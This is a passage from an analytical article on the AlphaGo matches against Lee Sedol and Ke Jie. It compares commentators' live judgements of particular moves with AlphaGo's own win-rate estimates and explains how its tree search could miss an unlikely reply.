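Twenty moves later the whole left side was still unsettled, and Lee invaded Black's area at the top with move 80 at G17. AlphaGo replied on the left with D14, a shoulder hit on a white stone at C13, although the natural reply would have been near the invading stone. Shoulder hits are normally played on the fourth line, as this one was, so only its timing was surprising.

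Two viewers recalled Kim Myungwan's reaction in comments under the same video. According to decidrophob, Kim said that if AlphaGo knew that D14 worked, then it knew the entire board and Lee had no chance. The other viewer recalled a commentator, who must be Kim, saying that if D14 was a good move, the program was stronger than he was. The second viewer added that he was very impressed. In both versions, Kim could not tell whether the move worked.

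That was a sensible way to comment on D14, because the move's value depended on Lee's invasion at the top, White's territory on the left and the long string of black stones that Takao thought was a burden. Over the next few moves Lee strengthened his invading stones and took points along the left edge, while AlphaGo built a wall from D12 to D14 beside its stone at E12. The wall stood between the string and the upper left corner, where Black was strong, which made the string harder to attack. Nobody could confirm all of that by reading out a single sequence, and Kim would have had to trust AlphaGo's estimate of several open areas at once.

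Kim's stream started late, so he may already have known some of the later moves when he reached D14, but even then he did not claim to have an answer. Around move 150 he was still finding almost no fault with Lee's play. This fits the more pessimistic half of his conditional judgment, though he is not known to have returned to D14 and said so.

### An Younggil on moves 151, 157 and 159

Accounts of game two often mention Black 151, 157 and 159 because An Younggil called them "brilliant". AlphaGo played them at O14, O12 and M13, around a white stone at N12 that Lee had placed near the start of the game. By the end of this exchange, two other white stones, at K13 and N14, were stranded inside Black's area in the upper centre.

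An wrote his comment in a report on Go Game Guru, when he already knew that AlphaGo had won. He thought control of the game had changed hands several times before the endgame, so he presumably saw these moves as the point where AlphaGo took control for good. Korean coverage was similar. HanCinema's *Computer Beats Go Champion Again* says that victory once seemed within Lee's reach, until AlphaGo landed "a disabling blow in the latter stages", but does not identify the move. Neither account mentions anyone doubting the three moves during play, so both are poor evidence that experts misjudged AlphaGo live.

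### Black 167 and the "declaration of victory"

Commentators said that Black 167 looked like a blatant mistake and seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, but the accounts that repeat this don't name the commentators or their broadcast.

Judging by the game record, the commentators were probably alarmed because AlphaGo seemed to give up a corner for a small gain in the centre. With move 166, at O19 on the top edge, Lee threatened Black's upper right corner. AlphaGo ignored the threat and played L11 in the centre, which left three white stones one move from capture. Lee saved them at N11, AlphaGo had to connect at K11, and Lee returned to the corner with O17. By move 174 he had cut off six black stones there, with only one empty point beside them. AlphaGo played on the lower side instead of trying to rescue them.

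Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned at move 211, according to the British Go Association. The commentators' complaint about the corner may have been accurate, but the chance they thought they saw for Lee was not enough. AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning and ignores the margin, so a move that loses points does not necessarily make it less likely to win. Takao's criticism of the lower side was of a different kind, because he thought AlphaGo was getting the worse of the position.

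In the report on game three that he wrote with Ormerod, An Younggil offered a new way to interpret moves like Black 167. He asked whether a slack-looking AlphaGo move that people may regard as a mistake should perhaps be viewed as "a declaration of victory". This was two days after Black 167, and AlphaGo had since won the match by taking a 3–0 lead.

An's suggestion fits Black 167 well, but commentators would have found it hard to use on air. A slack move can look the same whether the program is safely ahead or has misread the position. Commentators could tell the two apart only if they knew who was winning, and in game two they did not. Viewers could also have used the suggestion to explain away any bad move by AlphaGo, but in game four, the day after An's report, several of its moves really were bad.

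### Game three: a move elsewhere as a ko loomed

Commentators found less to object to in game three. Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association's stream considered the game lost for Lee by move 35. Lee had to complicate the game, and from move 131 he worked towards a large ko inside White's area along the bottom. AlphaGo played move 148 at J18, on the second line from the top, while that fight was still unresolved.

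Playing elsewhere during a ko fight is damaging unless the move is itself a threat. An and Ormerod singled out White 148, at J18, for this reason. They described it as coming in the middle of a complex ko fight and saw it as a sign that AlphaGo was confident it was winning. In the game record, however, Lee first captured in the lower left ko at move 151, when he played D3 and took the white stone at C3. AlphaGo therefore played J18 when the ko was only threatening to start, which gave Lee an extra move to prepare. Few players would take that risk lightly, but it was smaller than the risk of abandoning a ko after both sides had begun to capture and recapture.

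An and Ormerod were writing after Lee had resigned, and no known report has a commentator calling the move slack during the game. The other surviving professional comments on game three were also made afterward. The American Go E-Journal quoted Redmond as saying that AlphaGo had been "ready for everything, including the kō fights". Lee Hyunwook, a Korean 8-dan professional, told Google that the program had played almost perfectly, and he thought that Lee Sedol had varied his moves at the end to learn more about it. After game four, Song Taegon said that professionals had started to rethink moves they used to regard as bad, but he gave no example.

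The table includes White 94 of game one because it is the only case here where someone, an amateur on a forum, is known to have changed their judgement while following the game.

| Move | Judgement during play | Speaker | Revised during the broadcast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, White 94 (M2) | An endgame move, played early | Joaz Banbeck, an amateur, on the forum | Yes, by Uberdude on the forum, after White 102 |
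| Game 1, White 102 (R10) | "Spectacular"; no criticism known | Uberdude; Kim Seongryong described Lee as stunned, perhaps after the game | No criticism to revise |
| Game 1, White 116 (C17) | Expected D17, but raised no objection | Michael Redmond, as mitsun recalled | No revision known |
| Game 2, Black 15 (Q5) | None known | None known | No criticism to revise |
| Game 2, lower-left fight (moves 41–60) | Clearly good for White | Takao Shinji, as decidrophob recalled | No revision known |
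| Game 2, Black 81 (D14) | If it works, Lee has no chance | Kim Myungwan, as two viewers recalled | No final verdict known |
| Game 2, Black 151, 157 and 159 | None known; praised after the game | An Younggil, in writing | No criticism to revise |
| Game 2, Black 167 (L11) | A blatant mistake | Unnamed commentators | Not known; An reinterpreted such moves after game three |
| Game 3, White 148 (J18) | None known; praised after the game | An Younggil and David Ormerod, in writing | No criticism to revise |

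## Who was ahead: commentators' estimates beside AlphaGo's own

Whether a quiet move is slack or safe depends on who is winning, and in Seoul the commentators and DeepMind's team often disagreed about that. The commentators estimated a lead in points, while DeepMind's engineers saw a win rate, so some of the disagreement was real and some came from comparing two different quantities.

### How a small lead can be a safe one

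An invented model shows how the two quantities relate. Suppose that one player has an expected lead of *m* points. Suppose also that if strong players finished the game many times over, the final margins would follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around *m*, with a standard deviation of *s* points. The leader's chance of winning is then

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{s}\right),$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. Take a lead of 2 points. If several areas are still open and *s* is 5, then *m/s* is 0.4 and the leader wins about 66% of the time. If the board is nearly settled and *s* is 1, then *m/s* is 2 and the leader wins about 98% of the time. A commentator who reports only the lead would describe both positions in the same words.

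The same model can include a commentator's doubts about the count. Suppose the commentator also puts the lead at 2 points but knows that this count has an error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard deviations of independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total spread rises from 5 to 5.8 points in the open position and from 1 to 3.2 in the settled one. A less careful commentator might miscount by 3 points and put the leader 1 point behind.

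| The commentator's count (invented figures) | Several areas open (*s* = 5) | Nearly settled (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader ahead by 2, no doubt about the count | 66% | 98% |
| Leader ahead by 2, count uncertain by about 3 | 63% | 74% |
| Miscounted: leader behind by 1 | 42% | 16% |

Uncertainty about the count hardly changes the odds of winning while much of the board is open, but it matters a great deal near the end. So even if commentators counted as well late in a game as in the middle, their estimates of the odds would be least accurate, compared with a well-informed program's, in the closing stage. In Seoul, Lee was usually in overtime by then, and the commentators had the least time to count.

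In an example usually credited to DeepMind, AlphaGo would choose a 1.5-point win with a probability of 99% over a 20-point win with a probability of 80%. In the invented model, the 20-point win has a spread of about 24 points, which suggests a fight over a very large group, and the 1.5-point win has a spread of about 0.6. The figure of 1.5 also fits the scoring. Under Chinese rules, each of the 361 points normally goes to one side or the other, so the difference between the two totals is odd. If Black has 7 points more than White on the board, Black loses by half a point after komi of 7.5. With 9 more, Black wins by 1.5, the smallest win Black can have.

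A program that chooses this way can also mislead anyone keeping a running count. Under the model, a program leading by 8 points with a spread of 8 has a win rate of 84%. If it plays a safe move that leaves it 2 points ahead with a spread of 1, its win rate rises to 98%, but the commentator sees it give up 6 points and the game become close.

Margins in real games don't follow a bell curve, since a single dead group can shift the score by dozens of points. But small leads and high win rates did occur together. In *Challenge Match*, the written commentary on game five, Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016) put AlphaGo's win rate at 92% after move 144, while calling its lead small and its endgame analysis trustworthy.

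A win rate is only an estimate. DeepMind trained the value network on positions from games the program had played against itself, so the network predicts how a game between players like AlphaGo would end from a given position. It doesn't account for a tired opponent in overtime, and its figure can be badly wrong if it misjudges a fight, as it was in game four, when AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at about 70% before losing. DeepMind's team had better information than the commentators in the first three games, but they didn't know for certain that it was better.

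### Game one: "very close"

The University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that professionals, judging by the Fan Hui games, gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance of winning each game against Lee. Someone who believed that could see an even position midway through game one and still expect Lee to win, because the program would presumably lose ground later.

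Jiang Zhujiu, a Chinese 9p, reasoned similarly when he spoke to the news site ifeng after the game. According to Zhu (2016) in *AlphaGo首胜李世石* ("AlphaGo's first win over Lee Sedol"), Jiang thought Lee had begun superbly, then relaxed and made a mistake unworthy of his level. He and others had expected AlphaGo to be formidable in the endgame but doubted it would still be in contention by then, and Jiang said that without the mistake it would not have been. He had expected that if AlphaGo won any game, it would be the fifth.

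Reports written during the game were more cautious. *Lee Se-dol, AlphaGo in tight first race* (2016), a press report, said that the fighting had become complicated after 40 minutes and that neither player had a commanding lead after an hour and 20 minutes. It also quoted "the U.S. commentator" as disliking a move AlphaGo had just made, which the reporter considered rather clumsy. The report does not identify the move or the commentator.

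The best account of what DeepMind knew comes from Tanguy Chouard, an editor at *Nature*, who watched the game with Hassabis and Silver. *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016) reports that Hassabis passed his phone to other Google executives about three hours into the game, and their smiles showed that they expected to win. Hassabis was getting his information from the engineers following AlphaGo's evaluation. When Chouard asked Silver how the program saw the game, Silver whispered, "It's looking good". Towards the end, Redmond told the audience that the game was still "very close". Hassabis frowned and shook his head, and then Lee resigned.

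Play began at 04:00 GMT, and Zhu gives the time of Lee's resignation as 15:34 in Beijing, or 07:34 GMT. The executives were therefore smiling at about 07:00. Citi FM's *Googles AI beats world Go champion in first of five matches* (2016), which republishes a BBC report, says that Lee seemed to have the upper hand for most of the game, until AlphaGo took an unassailable lead in the last 20 minutes, or from about 07:14. DeepMind's team was thus perhaps a quarter of an hour ahead of the BBC, though both times are approximate. The BBC could also have counted the 20 minutes back from the resignation, since Chouard thought that the commentators remained confused until just before it. The YouTube audience peaked at 07:31, so close to 100,000 people were probably still hearing that the game could go either way three minutes before it ended.

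Redmond could have been right that the score was close. Hassabis shook his head because AlphaGo was very likely to win, which is compatible with a narrow margin. Google also described the game as neck-and-neck in its match report, and DW's *Computer 1, human 0 in Go match* (2016) said experts considered it close. Lee resigned with the endgame unfinished, so there is no official score to check these judgments against.

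Some evidence suggests, though, that Redmond and AlphaGo disagreed about who was ahead, not just about how safe the lead was. One viewer, writing the day after game two or soon afterwards, remembered Redmond saying late in game one that he did not think it would be close, and took him to mean that Lee would win comfortably. The viewer also thought the resignation surprised Redmond. This account is from memory, and Redmond did not name a winner in the remark it reports. But if he had believed Lee was well ahead and later called the game "very close", he had moved some way towards AlphaGo's estimate by the end.

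Kim Myungwan may have concluded sooner that AlphaGo was ahead. Another viewer recalled that by the end of the fighting in the lower right, Kim was fairly sure AlphaGo was winning. When the program then gave up about 1.5 points in that corner, Kim guessed that it did so because it would win anyway. An Younggil gave the same explanation for such moves three days later. Kim's reported confidence is a little hard to reconcile with his cry of disbelief when Lee resigned, unless he simply found it hard to believe that a computer had beaten Lee.

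Even after game one, people disagreed about when AlphaGo had taken the lead. Lee said at the press conference that he had made a mistake early on and that it had burdened him throughout. Jiang thought Lee had played the early part superbly. A poster in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs Alpha go* thought AlphaGo had gained the lead on the right side, where it had invaded at move 102, and David Ormerod's written report identified move 129 as Lee's losing move. Only Lee's account implies that AlphaGo was ahead for most of the game. But Silver, who had seen the program's statistics, told Chouard that Lee had pushed AlphaGo to its limits. That suggests its win rate was not comfortably high throughout, so the commentators' uncertainty may have been about right for much of the game.

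The result changed Redmond's expectations immediately. According to the Future of Life Institute, when Garlock announced that a computer had beaten a 9-dan professional, Redmond replied that it would probably happen again.

### Game two: growing confidence in one room, changing opinions in the other

According to Motherboard, Redmond began the next day's broadcast by suggesting that Lee might have underestimated AlphaGo. He thought its opening was stronger than in its earlier games. Although he no longer seemed to assume that the human would win, he and the other commentators still could not decide who was ahead.

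The British Go Association described game two as very even throughout. Hassabis, who had been following the program's figures, gave a different account after the game. He said AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point, when the professionals on air couldn't tell who was ahead, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). In the fuller version that the British Go Association quotes, he said AlphaGo's estimate rose steadily through the second half while the professionals "kept changing their minds about who was winning", which left his own team not very confident towards the end.

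The team had reason to worry, because the win rate came from the same networks and search that chose the moves. An error in reading an important fight would have led to both wrong moves and a high win rate despite them. A rising estimate was therefore not independent confirmation that the moves were good. The commentators judged the games independently, and several were 9-dan professionals, so a well-calibrated observer who saw both the win rate and the broadcasts should have been less certain than AlphaGo's figure suggested.

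Hassabis was more definite about the program itself. GeekWire's *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol in Go showdown* quotes him as saying that AlphaGo played in a more confident style than the day before and "seemed to know what was happening". All these remarks came after the win, when it was easy to see the rising estimate as justified. He gave no figure for any particular move, and neither did Silver when he whispered to Chouard. For games one and two, the public can therefore compare commentators' opinions about the board only with general statements about AlphaGo's confidence.

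Takao, the Korean press and the expert commentary cited in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* all judged at some stage that Lee was doing well or leading. According to the same post, AlphaGo's own evaluation was said to show a steady advantage over the last quarter of the game. The post also explains why it was difficult to decide between these views. Chess programs had found many errors in classic commentaries on chess games, but in March 2016 the only Go program of similar strength was AlphaGo, whose evaluation was the one in dispute.

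In their written commentary on game five, Fan and colleagues suggest why commentators changed their minds. They write that professionals agree judgement is the hardest part of Go, and that the hardest part of judgement is finding a reference point to compare a local result with. One technique is to remove matching pairs of stones, or imagine the moves played in another order, until the position resembles one whose value is known. This takes time and works best on a corner or side that both players have finished with. Game two had several large areas that depended on one another, including the open centre and the string of black stones that Takao called a burden, so a commentator who changed the estimate for one area had to revise the others.

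One viewer noticed a smaller example in the upper right. Redmond had pointed out several times that White could attack there, and when AlphaGo ignored a move in that area, he at first called the move big. He then counted and found that it was worth only about a point. The viewer suspected that a habit of valuing corners and edges, together with surprise at AlphaGo's gains in the centre, had affected Redmond's first estimate. That may be so, but Redmond checked his estimate and corrected it, as a commentator should. The same viewer also recalled that, long before the game ended, Redmond acknowledged AlphaGo was winning. The professionals were probably less uniformly confused than Hassabis's summary suggests.

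Lee agreed with the program, saying that he had never felt ahead and that the game was a very clear loss. This is strong evidence, because he had spent more time on the position than any commentator. It is not conclusive, because Go players are expected to be modest at press conferences, particularly after a defeat. Also, according to the British Go Association, Lee said after game three that he had missed chances in game two. He could have missed chances without ever having led, but the fact that he still regretted them two days later suggests that the game had been in some doubt.

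The commentators' judgments came closest to AlphaGo's estimate in the last phase of the game. Yoo blamed Lee's mistakes in overtime, and AlphaGo's estimate was rising over the same moves. Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned, so at some stage the margin had become large enough for any professional to count. The commentators' main failure was in the long middle section, where they were not yet confident that AlphaGo was ahead, although its own estimate was already high.

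### Game three: early agreement

Game three left much less to disagree about. The British Go Association describes how Lee built a framework, a loose outline of stones around a large area, and invited AlphaGo to approach his corner so that he could attack. AlphaGo defended accurately and extended its position with an "elephant move", a diagonal jump of two points. The attack failed, much of the framework was gone, and Lee struggled from then on. A failed attack is easy for a professional to judge because the attacker has usually given up territory for the chance to profit from attacking.

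Andrew Jackson's verdict that Lee had lost by move 35 fits this account. It is the only surviving broadcast remark in which a commentator conceded a game and gave a move number. China Daily's *AlphaGo takes 3-0 lead in historic match with Lee Sedol* (2016) says only that Lee resigned when AlphaGo's lead had clearly become too large to overcome, as in the first two games. If Jackson was right, Lee's position was lost for most of the game's 176 moves.

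Lee blamed pressure for his loss. Redmond, a 9-dan commentator, judged Lee's play more kindly. He called it a powerful fighting game that was true to Lee's style, and thought no professional could have beaten Lee that day. Redmond said this after the result, but it implies that AlphaGo had played better than any professional could have. Three days earlier, professionals had been discussing how far a computer might be behind Lee.

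| Game and stage | Commentators | AlphaGo's side | Lee, after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, after 80 minutes | No commanding lead for either side | Unreported | Had already made a costly mistake, if "early" means by this stage |
| Game 1, about three hours | Unclear who was ahead | "Looking good" (Silver) | Still carrying the burden of it |
| Game 1, near the end | "Very close" (Redmond) | Hassabis shook his head | Resigned soon afterwards |
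| Game 2, second half | Kept changing their minds | Confident, and increasingly so | Never felt ahead |
| Game 3, move 35 | Lost for Lee (Jackson) | Unreported | Felt too much pressure |

### Ke Jie in 2017: the closest score and the closest game

Ke Jie, playing Black, lost the first game in Wuzhen by half a point, the smallest margin by which White can win. If every point on the board belonged to one player or the other, Black must have had 184 points and White 177, which komi raised to 184.5. One more point for Black at White's expense would have reversed the result.

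The final score is a poor measure of how close Ke came to winning, because AlphaGo gives up points to make a win safer. A game it has controlled for hours can end with the same score as one that was in doubt until the last move. A commentator who called game one close would have been right about the points but could still have misled an audience about Ke's chances.

In game two, by contrast, AlphaGo rated Ke's play highly, although he resigned after 155 moves in the shortest of the eight games. During the game, Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, posted on Twitter that, according to the program, Ke was playing perfectly at that moment. In Seoul, audiences had normally learned AlphaGo's evaluations only after a game was over. 9to5Google (2017) reported that AlphaGo rated Ke's first 50 moves as near perfect and his first 100 as the best it had faced. Ke had thought he was close to winning, and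 Hassabis said that his team's hearts had been fluttering too.

So AlphaGo rated the game Ke lost by half a point as less difficult than the one he resigned, the opposite of what the results alone would suggest.

The "near perfect" rating was based only on AlphaGo's own estimate of whether each move lowered Ke's chances, so in practice it measured how far his moves differed from the ones AlphaGo would have chosen. A move better than AlphaGo's choice might look like a small mistake. The rating is good evidence that Ke gave AlphaGo little to exploit in the first 50 moves, but weaker evidence about how a perfect player would have judged them.

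The game ended with the kind of exchange that had confused people in Seoul. Many groups were in danger at once, and Ke had a chance to sacrifice a ko and two of his own groups to capture two of AlphaGo's on an even larger scale. At move 137 AlphaGo connected its stones and settled the ko. Ke, playing White, gained enormously in the lower left, but according to the American Go E-Journal, AlphaGo took still more in the lower right and Ke could not control the whole upper left. AlphaGo's lead in territory was then decisive. In 2016, when AlphaGo seemed to surrender a corner with Black 167 of game two, commentators had thought the move a blatant mistake. The journal's report presents the concession at move 137 as part of a profitable exchange from the start. However, it was published after Ke had resigned, so it cannot show whether anyone on air had doubted the move.

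Players had become more willing to trust the program's estimates. After game two, Ke asked to play White again in the last game. CGTN's *World top weiqi player Ke Jie loses 2nd match against AlphaGo* reports that he said he had seen AlphaGo's analysis and that White, who moves second, had the better winning rate. He added that he had performed better as White. Ke treated the program's estimate as information about Go and used it to improve his chances against AlphaGo. DeepMind had already noted in its commentaries on the Lee match that AlphaGo's data favoured White. Before game five of that match, in 2016, Lee had instead asked for Black because he had won with White and wanted to show that he could win with either colour.

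He had also adopted some of its moves. Google's *AlphaGo’s next move* (2017) describes him opening with a stone on a 3-3 point, on the third line from both edges of a corner, which AlphaGo favoured. Lian Xiao, an 8-dan player who partnered AlphaGo in an exhibition game the day after game two, said later that he had wanted to understand how it thought, but had perhaps ended up dragging it towards his own ideas.

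Another exhibition game tested the method that commentators use. Five leading Chinese professionals played AlphaGo as a team, using a study board to lay out and argue about variations, according to the American Go E-Journal. They had more help than most commentators, since there were five of them and they could finish discussing a position before choosing a move, yet they still lost by resignation. The players took the game light-heartedly, so it does not show the best they could have done, but it makes it harder to blame the confusion in Seoul entirely on the pace of a live broadcast.

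The evidence that commentators deferred to AlphaGo is less direct. After months of studying its online games, they had good reason to assume that an odd move had a purpose. But even if they trusted its moves, they still had to decide who was ahead, and in Wuzhen the broadcasters had no running win rate from AlphaGo to help them. They had Hassabis's occasional posts, and in the best-known one he described how well Ke was playing but didn't give either side's chances.

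## Games four and five: when commentators said AlphaGo had blundered

Lee had already lost the match when game four began on 13 March 2016. In the first two games, AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning had looked like a better guide to the position than the commentary. In game four that estimate was badly wrong for about eight moves, and Lee won. Two days later, in game five, commentators thought the program had made a similar mistake, but its estimate hardly moved and it won.

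### A lost cause until move 78

Lee had White in game four and used a strategy that Japanese players call amashi, in which White takes secure territory early, lets Black build a large framework, and invades it at the last minute. Redmond compared this with the play of Shuwa, a 19th-century Japanese master whose invading stones were almost impossible to kill (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). He thought Lee had been trying the strategy since game two and that it had not worked until game four. The strategy makes most of the game depend on one fight, which may suit a player who keeps losing small exchanges.

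Lee invaded at the top with moves 40 to 48. AlphaGo answered with a shoulder hit at Q10, gave up four stones elsewhere and took the initiative. Lee probed its position with moves 72 to 76 without provoking an error, and by then commentators had begun to think he had lost the game. Commentators on Baduk TV remarked more than once that he was not playing as he would against a human professional, according to the forum poster Kirby in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016), a thread started a few hours after the game. Charles Matthews, an amateur 3 dan, wrote in the same thread that Redmond had seen AlphaGo's move 77 as an attempt to keep things simple and had not anticipated Lee's reply.

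That reply was L11, the empty point between AlphaGo's black stones at K11 and M11. Players call this move a wedge. Lee's white stone had only two empty points next to it, L10 below and L12 above, so AlphaGo could immediately threaten to capture it from either side. But Lee hoped to use other gaps in the surrounding black stones while AlphaGo dealt with the wedge. AlphaGo played K10, which did not threaten the stone directly. Lee's group in the centre eventually broke out.

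Gu Li called the wedge, move 78, a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it. Redmond told Google after the game that it was "really brilliant" and had enabled Lee to win. But on the American Go Association's stream, Kim Myungwan and his guest Hajin Lee could not make the wedge work if Black gave the correct answer, L10. Uberdude, who had seen parts of that stream, doubted that Gu would praise the move so highly if it failed against the best defence. A poster called Solomon, an amateur 5 dan, however, found the passages in Gu's and Ke Jie's streams where they discussed the move, and neither had looked at L10. An Younggil also said he had not seen L10 while watching.

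So at least some of the praise came from professionals who had not examined Black's strongest reply. Kim had examined it, and he was right about the position, although Lee won the game. Redmond concluded the next day that White 78 did not work, and AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) shows KataGo keeping a comfortable lead after it. Lee said at the press conference, in Kirby's translation, that he had feared losing again, could find no other move however hard he looked, and was bewildered by the praise.

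### AlphaGo's estimate from move 79 to the resignation

During game four, Hassabis described on Twitter what AlphaGo's figures showed. International Business Times' *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* (2016) quotes his post that the program "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87", and that his team was now in trouble. He then said that the mistake was at move 79 and that AlphaGo had come to that realization only around move 87. According to NPR (2016), he added that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the output of the value network, which had been around 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87".

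DeepMind had set AlphaGo to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%, and it resigned after move 180. The sharp drop at move 87 took that estimate from a likely win to a likely loss, but if the rule applied throughout the game, the estimate stayed at 20% or higher for about 90 more moves.

AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed high for eight moves after it answered the wedge wrongly at move 79, although its position was no longer good. The 70% estimate before that move may have been right, since Black probably had a good answer to the wedge. The defeat alone does not show that 70% was too high, because a player with a 70% chance of winning loses three games in ten.

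### How a search can miss an unlikely reply

Lecture slides from the University of Alberta distinguish exact knowledge of how a line of play ends from heuristic knowledge, which is an estimate. In the middle of a Go game, almost all of AlphaGo's knowledge was heuristic, so the result depended on which continuations it sampled.

Google put the chance of White 78 being played at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37 in game two. Move 37 was one of AlphaGo's own options, so AlphaGo could examine it directly. An unlikely reply by the opponent is further down the search tree, where AlphaGo spends much less time.

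Some invented figures show how quickly the number of visits falls as the search goes deeper. Suppose that AlphaGo searches for a minute at 10,000 positions a second, which gives 600,000 passes through the tree. Each expected move on the way to a critical position gets 30% of the passes that reach the position where it is played. In the critical position, White has a strong reply to which the policy network gives a probability *P* of 0.0001. If all the moves there evaluate equally well, the bonus in the search formula divides the visits roughly in proportion to *P*, so the strong reply gets about one in 10,000 of the visits to that position.

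| Expected moves before the critical position | Passes that reach it | Tries of the strong reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (it is on the board now) | 600,000 | 60 |
| 1 | 180,000 | 18 |
| 2 | 54,000 | 5 |
| 3 | 16,200 | 1 |
| 4 | 4,860 | 0 |

Trying a move once may not be enough either, because the search evaluates the position just after the reply, when the point of the move may not yet be visible. If that evaluation is poor, *Q* for the move is low and the search is less likely to try it again. *Q* is also an average, so it changes slowly when later visits give different results. After 1,000 visits to a position averaging 70% for Black, another 100 averaging 20% lower *Q* only to about 65%.

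David Ormerod suggested on Go Game Guru that the search had pruned the important sequence and left it "off the search radar", a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods AlphaGo used. Strictly, AlphaGo's formula never removes a move, but a line the search never visits has no effect on the program's choice.

This explains well why AlphaGo allowed the wedge. It explains less well why AlphaGo then chose K10, because the low probability of Lee's move no longer mattered once he had played it. Later in the same thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), Uberdude suggested that the program could reuse analysis from earlier moves, and that it would have had very little stored for a reply it had rated so unlikely. He also thought AlphaGo had answered faster than usual. Another poster, yoyoma, replied with a chart of thinking times, which showed the usual minute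 or so for move 79 and a longer think at move 87. In yoyoma's view, more time at move 79 would probably not have helped, because the problem was too deep in the search tree.

The timing of the dive supports yoyoma's explanation. Each move played on the board brings a hidden reply one row up the table, which more than triples the number of visits to the position where it matters. The search could therefore have missed a reply four or more moves deep at move 79 and found it by move 87 without working any differently. But the value network may instead have evaluated the fight wrongly until it was nearly over, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. DeepMind did not know at first either. Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* quotes Hassabis as saying, "We're not sure what happened yet."

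Robert Jasiek went further in the thread, arguing that AlphaGo did not read at all, because reading means working through every interesting move in a local fight and AlphaGo only sampled some of them. Uberdude answered that by this definition people don't read either. An Younggil's experience with L10 supports Uberdude's point, as does Redmond and Gu's failure to anticipate L11.

### Moves 79 to 101 as people judged them

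Written accounts of game four agree that AlphaGo played badly after the wedge, but they seldom record which commentators criticized which moves, or when. *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI* (2016), a report from the day of the game, says that AlphaGo's baffling moves made commentators wonder whether they were seeing mistakes or unusual strategies that would eventually work. The first three games had given them good reason to consider the second possibility. The report doesn't name the commentators or the moves.

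| Black's moves | Judgment | Source and time |
|---|---|---|
| 79 (K10) | A mistake | Hassabis, during the game; Google attributes the same view to commentators |
| 83 and 85 (N8, P8) | Appropriate | Ormerod, after the game |
| 87 (Q9) | The point where AlphaGo "got confused" | Hassabis, during the game |
| 87 to 101 (Q9, R9, L10, S9, Q13, C4, P15, T9) | Typical errors of Monte Carlo programs | Ormerod, after the game |
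| Not specified | Mistakes, or perhaps unusual strategies | Unnamed commentators, during the game |

Three of the moves, R9, S9 and T9, extended a line of black stones to the right-hand edge between white stones above and below. Another, C4, was a single stone in the lower left, between two white stones and far from the fight. The Korea Times (2016) also mentions several "strange" moves in the middle of the game. The British Go Association places the strange moves towards the end, when AlphaGo calculated that it was behind, and says they seemed designed to test Lee but lost points.

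A program that maximizes its win rate can produce such moves once it is losing. For example, a quiet move might save three points but still lose in 95% of the simulated continuations. A crude threat loses points if White answers it, but Black wins in the 10% of simulations where White fails to answer. The program chooses the threat because it has the higher simulated win rate, although no professional would miss the answer. Black's position is then worse, and the program faces a similar choice on the next turn. A human in the same trouble would try to set a problem that Lee might get wrong.

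These moves may have contributed to AlphaGo's loss as much as K10 did. Ormerod thought that Lee had taken the lead by move 92, and An Younggil called Black 105 the final losing move. If An was right, Black's position was difficult but still winnable nearly 20 moves after the win rate fell sharply.

After the game, Hassabis became somewhat more generous to Lee in explaining the defeat, saying that Lee had "pressured" AlphaGo into mistakes. yoyoma suspected that this was public relations. Lee had given AlphaGo a position it was bad at judging, though a program cannot feel pressure, and he seems to have understood why that worked. *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* (Janjevic, 2016) reports that Lee named as weaknesses AlphaGo's difficulty playing Black and its poor responses to unexpected moves.

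### Game five: the tombstone squeeze

AlphaGo played White in game five. It had three loosely placed stones in the lower right, at Q5, Q7 and R6, among stronger black ones. To make use of these three stones, it started a fight with move 48 at N6, cutting through Black's stones nearby. By move 59 the fight was over and White's stones there were dead.

Hassabis said AlphaGo had made a "bad mistake" early in the game. Redmond suggested that it had missed the tombstone squeeze, a well-known tesuji. The squeeze is used in capturing races, in which each side has surrounded some of the other's stones and whoever first runs out of liberties (the empty points next to a group) loses. The player adds a second stone to one that is already lost, lets the opponent capture both, and then throws another stone into the space they leave. The opponent uses up moves making the captures, and the capturing stones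 fill liberties that the opponent's own group needed.

The game record shows that AlphaGo's moves at S7 and S5, near the right-hand edge, left Lee's stone at S6 with one liberty. Lee added a second stone at T6 with move 53. AlphaGo took away another liberty at T7 with move 58, and Lee left the two stones there and played Q4. AlphaGo did not capture them until move 160, at T5, and Lee immediately played another stone at S6.

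A person who knows the shape sees the outcome at once, but a program that hasn't learned it has to work out a long sequence in which Black repeatedly sacrifices stones. Sacrifices are usually bad moves, so the policy network may well have rated some of these as unlikely, and the search would then have explored them too little, as it did White's chances in game four. *part 10 review of game 5 alphago* (2016) agrees with Redmond that the program was apparently unfamiliar with the tesuji.

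Redmond told Google that move 48 looked like a mistake "similar to the mistake in Game Four". According to the British Go Association, he estimated during the game that it lost only about five points, so he did not consider it fatal. Google wrote in its report that the move "could have been a creative and effective new move". Google had an interest in saying so, but the suggestion was not absurd given how AlphaGo had played the previous week.

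### Fan Hui's account of the same fight

In their written commentary, Fan and colleagues put the error later. They considered the cut at move 48 severe, and thought even Black's safest answer to White's next move would have lost at least ten points. They also judged White 54 excellent. By move 57, many of the live commentaries had found a problem for Black, because White could connect its stones in a way that Black could not safely attack. Instead of connecting that way, AlphaGo played 58 at T7, and the group died.

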